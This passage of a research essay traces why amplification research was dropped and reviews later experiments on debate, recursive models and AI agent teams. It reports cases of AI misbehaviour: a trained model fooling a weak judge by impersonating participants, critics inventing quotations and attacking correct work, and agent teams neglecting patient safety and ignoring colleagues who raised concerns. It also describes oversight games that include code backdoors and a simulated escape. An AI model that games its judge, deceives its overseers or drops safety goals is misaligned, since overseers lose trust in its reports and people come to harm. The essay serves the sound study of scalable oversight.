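| January 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI |
| September 2021 | OpenAI publishes the book experiment |
| March 2022 | OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper |

### What GPT-2 could do for Ought

Ought used people in 2019 because it thought machine learning wasn't advanced enough for open-ended reasoning. It ran a few small projects with GPT-2 to estimate when models could replace people.

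In one experiment, Ought used Complex Web Questions, a public set of questions that each depend on several facts, such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently. Ought built a system that used GPT-2 to break each question into subquestions, looked up the answers on Google and combined them. It got about 30% of the questions right.

The other project used estimation questions that Ought had collected itself, such as how many cells are in an adult frog of a certain tiny species. A person might divide the volume of the frog by the volume of one of its cells. GPT-2 could learn to split questions this way only from a rigid format, with a formal restatement of the question, the subquestions and the formula for combining them. Even then, its predictions matched the human steps only 15% of the time on examples held back from training. That figure may understate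 its ability a little, because a different split can be just as good. But a tree needs many good splits in a row, and if each step matches 15% of the time independently, three in a row will match about 0.3% of the time.

Ought also tried to estimate how much training data it would need. Researchers had found in several other fields that halving a model's loss, a measure of its errors, multiplies the data needed by a constant factor, *k*. If *k* is 5, cutting the loss to an eighth takes 5³ = 125 times as much data. Ought found the same pattern on its splitting tasks, and estimates of *k* helped it choose the rigid format.

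Ought called this weak initial evidence that training language models to split questions might be promising. I put more weight on how far GPT-2 was from replacing the participants in Ought's experiments, who had to question two experts and work out which one was lying.

### Did stronger models change the plans?

GPT-3 came out about five months after Ought's experiments ended, so it can't be why they ended. But it helps explain what Ought did next, since Ought was testing features built on GPT-3 by that December and decided to build a product soon afterwards.

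Ought might still have stopped because it expected better models. It had always planned to automate its participants eventually, and it was in regular contact with people at OpenAI. But Ought has published no memo or post from late 2019 that gives this as a reason. The difficulties it described that autumn were poor strategies, careless mistakes and very large trees.

The evidence about OpenAI is more direct, because Christiano later described his plans there. In mid-2017 he and a colleague, Alec Radford, tried human feedback on an older type of language model, but the prototype didn't look good enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and to have a first amplification prototype around the end of that year. He later judged both estimates too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. On that basis, the amplification prototype would have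 taken about 45 months from mid-2017 instead of 18, which means it would have been ready in early 2021, around the time he left OpenAI.

In 2023 Christiano also wrote that he had expected debate and splitting up tasks to "start working interestingly" with Curie, a smaller model in the GPT-3 family. He thought he had been off by a factor of about 100. Outside estimates put Curie at around 7 billion parameters. If he meant model size, he now thought these methods needed about 700 billion parameters, four times as many as the largest GPT-3 model.

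According to one person's recollection, OpenAI's models were for several years good enough for human feedback but not for the methods that were supposed to build on it. OpenAI hasn't published amplification experiments on models of increasing size, which would be the obvious way to check this. Weak models also explain a delay better than a change of direction. If they had been the only obstacle, OpenAI would probably have returned to amplification once it had GPT-4, but it used GPT-4 models to build a critic and to study weak-to-strong generalization.

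### Ought's donors

Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in new donations in February 2020. Open Philanthropy gave $2,593,333 and Christiano gave $900,000. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $150,000, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $100,000, and smaller donors gave about $40,000 in total.

Open Philanthropy's share came from two grants. The first, awarded in November 2019, was $1 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2019)* (2019). The second, awarded in January 2020, was $1,593,333 according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020), but $1,333,333 according to Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020). The $260,000 difference matches the amount that Ought credited to a partnership with Effective Giving and the donor Ben Delo.

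Ought didn't end its experiments for lack of money. It received its two largest grants up to that point within weeks of ending them. In 2020 it spent about $1.2 million of a planned $2.5 million, partly because it hired more slowly than it had hoped and was no longer running experiments with people. It finished the year with about $3.1 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly two years.

A donor could still have pushed Ought towards a product, but no public grant condition or later statement from Ought or a donor shows this. Open Philanthropy gave its grants for general support, and in January 2020 it still described the work as research on factored cognition. A committee set the size of the January 2020 grant by combining its members' judgments, so no detailed reasoning for the amount was published.

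Open Philanthropy had been more specific in 2018, when its programme officer expected to lean strongly towards renewing the first grant if Ought's research progress looked impressive, and considered other measures of success less important. That gave Ought a reason to produce good research rather than to find users. Two years of inconclusive experiments may have made a change of direction attractive even if nobody asked for one, but this is speculation, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support anyway.

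The same 2018 document suggests that the interest in applications came from Ought. Before running any of its group experiments, Ought already expected to become more "application-driven" over time, depending on its results. By February 2020 it was calling itself a "research-product hybrid", though it said it was then working mostly with human experts. It hoped to help with questions such as whether to buy a house, how many people a company should hire and whether eating a lot of bread is really so bad.

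Of Ought's donors, Christiano could most easily have redirected it. He gave nearly a quarter of the $3.8 million and sat on the board, and Open Philanthropy had cited its trust in his judgment as a reason for its first grant. But he also had more reason than anyone to want amplification tested. With so few donors, a private conversation could have greatly influenced Ought without leaving any record.

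Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, a page in a database of grants, lists a $5 million grant in May 2022 for building Elicit but doesn't name the funder. Ought had already been building Elicit for more than a year, so the grant could at most have reinforced the decision to build it. Funding was a stated reason for a move only in 2023, when the board sold Elicit so that it could raise more money.

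### OpenAI's first product

In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) released its first commercial product, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to GPT-3 and receive a continuation. OpenAI wrote that commercial products were one way to ensure it had enough funding. It also let customers adapt the model using human feedback from users or paid labellers. In September OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft and reported tens of thousands of applications to use the interface.

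OpenAI used human feedback on simulated robots in 2017 and on GPT-2 in 2019, before it had any product to improve. Better products are one explanation for why human feedback later won, but they don't explain why the work began. Christiano said he did it to prepare for methods like amplification. Most machine learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in the problems that would come after it.

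The explanation works better for the period after mid-2020. According to Christiano, the second summarization project made human feedback look ready for production, and some members of his team began applying it there. Ryan Lowe came to head that work, which became a separate team and led to InstructGPT. Product work therefore drew people away from a small research group, but it didn't simply crowd out amplification, because the group also started the book experiment around this time.

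People still disagree about how much human feedback was worth commercially. Christiano argued in 2023 that it had mattered little to revenue so far, because training a model on good example conversations works nearly as well. He attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to a convenient interface and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. A critic replied that human feedback was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in public and had apparently not had the same training. The critic has a point about reliability, since a company can't easily sell a chatbot that insults its users. But ChatGPT's success can't explain why OpenAI made human feedback the first part of its alignment plan, because OpenAI had already done so when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

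OpenAI hasn't released internal budgets or staffing decisions that could show whether it chose human feedback over amplification for the revenue. The closest available evidence is *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), in which Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI and later joined ARC, wrote that the leadership controlled staffing and resources but largely left particular research directions to the researchers. If so, the leadership probably didn't directly order researchers to drop amplification for commercial reasons, though it could still have influenced their work through its control of resources.

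Hilton's post is best read with some caution. Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, reviewed a draft. In March 2026 Hilton added a note that many of the post's claims were no longer true, and warned that OpenAI's leadership tends to make misleading statements.

### The departures of 2020 and 2021

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. OpenAI expected the group's new project, which became Anthropic, to focus less on products and more on research. OpenAI also reorganized to bring research, products and safety closer together, and gave Murati responsibility for research and products.

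Participants in a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, listed others who left around the same time, including Chris Olah, who led research on interpreting neural networks, and Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Ben Mann, who had all worked on GPT-3. Years later, one participant noted that about 90% of the people mentioned in the thread were at Anthropic.

Amodei co-wrote both the amplification paper and the debate paper. He also managed Christiano in 2017, and persuaded him to use feedback from real people in the first experiment when Christiano was considering simulated feedback. Irving had built up the team working on language models in 2018, but he had already left for DeepMind, and Christiano had taken over the team. When Christiano left at the end of January 2021, none of the three people who wrote the debate paper remained at OpenAI.

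Most of the team didn't leave with the Anthropic founders, so the departures explain the end of amplification at OpenAI less well than they seem to. According to Hilton, OpenAI's main alignment group had seven members when the founders left. Four of them were still at OpenAI in August 2022, and none had gone to Anthropic. Most interpretability research at OpenAI did stop after Olah left, even though several members of his team stayed. By contrast, the alignment team published the book experiment eight months after Christiano left.

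Leike took over the team when Christiano left, and the 2022 plan relied mainly on recursive reward modeling, Leike's earlier project. If researchers mostly chose their own directions, as Hilton wrote, a new leader's preferences would matter a lot. I think this is the strongest case for staff changes as a cause, but it is an inference from the order of events. Neither Christiano nor Leike has published an account of the handover that describes a decision to drop amplification. Christiano had doubted since 2018 that the method was complete, so he might not have scaled it up if he had stayed.

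A shortage of people is a weaker explanation for later years. Hilton estimated that in August 2022 about 30 researchers at OpenAI worked on alignment and about 100 on making models more capable. The figure of 30 covers several teams, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier seven, but by then OpenAI could probably have staffed another amplification experiment if its researchers had wanted one.

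### A small circle of researchers

Ought and OpenAI shared people and ideas. Saunders joined Ought as a research intern in May 2019 and led its GPT-2 projects. Wu, who later led OpenAI's book experiment, helped adapt GPT-2 for those projects. Barnes and Ouyang gave Ought regular feedback on its experiments with people.

METR's page *William Saunders* lists Google and Ought as his employers before OpenAI. Saunders wrote in *William S's Shortform* that he worked on OpenAI's alignment team from 2021, first on critiques and then on using language models to explain how other language models work internally. He resigned in February 2024. His move to OpenAI can't have caused Ought's change of direction, because Ought had already ended the experiments and introduced Elicit.

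Saunders, Wu and Ouyang had all seen Ought's work up close, and all three co-wrote the 2022 paper on critiques. People who understood amplification well stayed at OpenAI or joined it, but they worked on critics instead, so a loss of expertise doesn't explain why amplification faded there.

Few people were ever involved. Ought had ten staff in August 2022, and most of their work went into Elicit. When somebody asked whether anyone else was still researching factored cognition, Ought wasn't sure, but it named Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind as people who were interested. In a field this small, a line of research can stop because a few people change their minds or their jobs, even if nobody decides to end it.

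Christiano connected all three organizations. According to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026, he led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. During that time he also helped fund and oversee Ought, and he founded ARC soon afterwards. The three organizations' moves away from amplification therefore shouldn't count as three independent judgments against it.

Outside pressures explain very little of ARC's move. Its early work was theoretical, so it didn't need strong models, and it had no product to sell. Christiano said he left OpenAI to return to theory. He left about a month after the announcement of Amodei's departure and seven months after the company's first product, so either could have influenced him, but he mentioned neither as a reason.

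## Do later experiments suggest that amplification was dropped too soon?

Later experiments only partly suggest that amplification was dropped too soon. Amplification works only if splitting a task makes a system more capable and the result stays trustworthy. In these experiments, splitting helped models a great deal on some tasks and hurt them on others. Models also learned long reasoning without it, so Ought and OpenAI probably lost little capability by moving on. There is more reason for regret about trustworthiness. In 2026 Google DeepMind found that an AI critic can keep a weak judge useful while a stronger model trains against that judge, which is close to what amplification was meant to achieve. But other experiments found that teams of AI agents can neglect safety goals that one agent would respect. None of these experiments ran amplification's full loop.

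### Does splitting make models more capable?

The clearest gains come on long inputs, because models become less accurate as their input grows, even when all of it fits in the context window. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps the text outside the model. The model writes code to search the text, cuts it into pieces and calls itself on them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini using this method beat ordinary GPT-5 on difficult tests with long inputs, at a lower cost per query. The method resembles OpenAI's book experiment, except that the model splits the text itself and can go back to the original.

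*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any computable problem can be split recursively. If a model can read *S* units of text at a time, recursion lets it carry out computations whose maximum length grows exponentially with *S*, to about e^(*cS*) steps for some constant *c*. A model that keeps all its work in view needs room for every step. But the pieces don't have to mean anything to a person, so Yudkowsky's objection that workers might carry out a program they didn't understand still applies.

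Results with teams of agents vary widely. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing a team. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial questions that divide easily, and up to 70.0% worse on planning, where each step depends on the last. Teams helped less when the single agent was already good, and teams without a central checker tended to pass errors along.

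*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used teams of copies of one model, as amplification does. On reasoning tasks, accuracy fell sharply once a team grew past its best size. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently did not benefit from working in teams. Christiano had expected splitting tasks to start working with Curie, which was probably about that size and much less capable than these models. The results therefore support his later view that he had been too optimistic.

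*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills can come close to the performance of a team of agents, with much less text and delay. Amplification needs a team to have only a small advantage over a single copy, but in every round, and a team may not have that advantage on tasks like planning.

### Can a weak judge learn from a debate?

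Most experiments on trust have used debate, which Christiano and Irving expected to succeed or fail together with amplification. The first results with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments. Judges had up to five minutes with the text and some relevant quotations. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

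*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection but hid the text from the judges. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo that had read the text argued for different answers over three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

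| Judge | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. The comparison with the adviser was a little unfair, because the AI judge believed it about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. A judge would be right half the time by always believing such an adviser. But *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge and still found that judges became more accurate as debaters improved.

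Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In these tasks, the judge was a weaker model but could see the whole problem. Debate worked better on every task than an adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. When no information was hidden from the judge, however, debate didn't consistently work better than letting the judge answer alone.

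The results probably differ because of what each judge lacked. If a judge hasn't read the story, a genuine quotation can supply the missing fact. Parrish's judges could look for the fact themselves, so the arguments had less to add. A judge who can see a whole proof but can't follow it needs help with reasoning, which a quotation can't provide. Amplification was also meant to help with reasoning, so Khan's impressive results support it less than they seem to.

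In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles to find out when a critic helps with reasoning. In three pairs, a critic made the judge substantially better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at classifying answers, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them, though five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit, and Ought's second layer of argument may not have helped either.

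People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about obscure scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still poor for a choice between two answers. A lone adviser didn't help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

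Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their verdicts. On panels where every AI judge was the same model, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Wentworth had feared something similar in large trees of workers. On panels of different models, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were wrong.

### What happens when a model trains on debate?

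A judge who does well on ordinary arguments may do badly once a model has been trained to win that judge's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and was not updated during training. The researchers knew the correct answers, but in the main experiments they used them only to measure the results.

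In the baseline, the model plays Alice, who writes a solution. The judge votes on it eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who writes a short critique before the judge votes. If Alice wins six of the eight votes, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated another participant, such as the judge. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

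That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the directly trained model. The steadiness matters more than the two-point gain, because people who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length. A single critique now helped less, but when Alice could also reply to Bob, her accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the normal judge and one critique. This is the best evidence so far for the hope behind amplification, that more help can make up for a weaker overseer.

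The debates themselves were less reassuring. In early runs with no word limit, Bob won almost every time by writing long critiques. Against the weakened judge, he often invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. When the researchers trained Bob on correct answers, he learned to recognize wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. OpenAI's work on critiques had found a similar gap between what a model can detect and what it can explain.

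Having Alice set out her solution in short numbered steps didn't help either. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then dropped quickly. Breaking up an answer for the judge is much simpler than splitting the work of checking it, so this result is only weak evidence about factored evaluation.

Other groups have found similar benefits and problems. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, training on a weak judge's verdicts made a model more accurate when a critic took part than when the model argued alone. But the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh language. In longer debates, it sometimes approved a solution at first and then attacked it in its last turn, when nobody could reply. The plotted results came from a single random seed.

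Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* approximated training by generating many answers and choosing the ones a judge rated highest. On programming problems, this made the answers less accurate, but adding a critic reversed the effect. Also choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference, perhaps because the problems were too easy.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested the critiques of critiques that Saunders and colleagues had suggested. It found that they helped people judge, but that AI critics were not yet as effective when AI also did the judging.

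All these experiments gave the judge help, which is the amplification half of the method. In DeepMind's experiment, the improved model never became the judge or assistant for an even stronger one, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last over several rounds.

### How far can a chain of overseers reach?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this from games between an overseer, called the Guard, and a usually stronger opponent, called Houdini. They gave each model a rating in each role, as in chess. If the ratings are *G* and *H*, the Guard wins with probability

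*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the chances that each step succeeds.

Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the final Houdini is 1,000 points more capable than the first Guard. Suppose also that the game gives the Guard a 700-point advantage when the two are equally capable. Direct oversight then works only 15% of the time, because Houdini still has a 300-point lead. If the difference in ability is split into six equal steps, each step works about 96% of the time and the whole chain works 76% of the time. But if the difference is 500 points and the Guard's advantage is only 200, direct oversight again works 15% of the time, and the best chain, which has two steps, works only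 18% of the time.

A long chain is therefore useful only if an overseer can reliably beat an equally capable opponent, an advantage that amplification is meant to provide.

Engels and colleagues applied the model to four games, with a target 400 points above the first Guard. The best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about secret identities), 10.0% in finding back doors in code and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks at random is right half the time. Encouragingly, though, more capable judges did better in debate, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing.

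These numbers are rough. The models played roles described in their prompts, and the estimates assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line. The researchers also didn't test how much a team of assistants would improve a Guard's rating, which an estimate for amplification would need.

The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argues that debate could provide a correct training signal if the model explores enough strategies, the people involved give good input and researchers solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses obfuscated arguments. Even if all three conditions hold, the argument covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous, and requires training to continue while the model is in use.

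### Do agents that delegate to copies of themselves use amplification?

An AI agent can now split a task, hand the pieces to copies of itself and combine their work, which are the first three steps of amplification's loop with a model in the person's place. But delegating doesn't change the model, so the next set of copies will have the same abilities unless somebody trains the model on the results. *D-CORE* (2026) comes closer to the full loop because it trains models to split up tasks, partly by having them learn from their own worked examples, but it is meant to improve tool use rather than oversight.

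A team of agents also lacks amplification's safety argument, which starts with a trustworthy person, because the team is built from a model that developers have trained in some other way. But the team still relies on amplification's assumption that trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole, and researchers can now test that assumption.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the consulting proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 when one agent wrote them and 0.38 when a team did. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics at all. When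 some agents raised concerns, others stopped emailing them.

The effect nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and one of the software tasks with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Even treating only those 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide whether to put saving lives or staying within budget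 first.

A more capable model doesn't reliably make a safer team of agents. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

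Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes that safety is someone else's job. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents and were less likely to notice harm or try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

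Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. Both measures give workers a view of the whole task, which factored cognition was meant not to need.

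This is the closest anyone has come to testing Yudkowsky's objection that well-meaning parts can add up to a harmful whole. It doesn't test amplification itself, because no person supervised the work and the tasks forced a conflict between goals. A coder who sticks to an assigned module is also following instructions, which is usually desirable. But amplification would need some way to keep track of the overall goal at every level of a much larger tree.

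### Did outcome training make splitting unnecessary?

While researchers were testing these methods, AI companies found another way to get long reasoning. A model works through a problem at length, a program checks only the final answer, and training makes successful reasoning more likely, so nobody has to design the steps. Elasky and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in 2024 and DeepSeek in 2025 as examples of this training producing models that rival the best people on tasks with checkable answers.

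The strongest argument that the organizations were right to move on is that outcome training would probably have overtaken any good methods they developed for people to split up mathematics or programming. Ought had warned in 2022 that this usually happens to systems with hand-designed parts. Models can also now decide for themselves when to split a task. Even in DeepMind's debate experiment, the model trained directly on correct answers did best.

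But outcome training needs outcomes that somebody can check. Kenton and colleagues point out that people who have the correct answers can train on them, and that oversight methods are needed most where people lack those answers. Their examples include open-ended research and decisions that involve competing values. Christiano's transit plan is a similar case. For such tasks, developers still rely on ratings from people or other models, and a model can learn to exploit those ratings, as Alice did. Checking only the final answer can also reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

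Outcome training is good evidence that capability doesn't require amplification, but it doesn't provide the oversight that amplification was meant to provide. A fairer test would use each improved model to help supervise the next, on tasks where the researchers know the answers but keep them out of training. DeepMind's experiment already includes most of what a first round would need. Arcadia Alignment is planning related work and is particularly interested in debates that reward players for splitting a problem into simpler claims.
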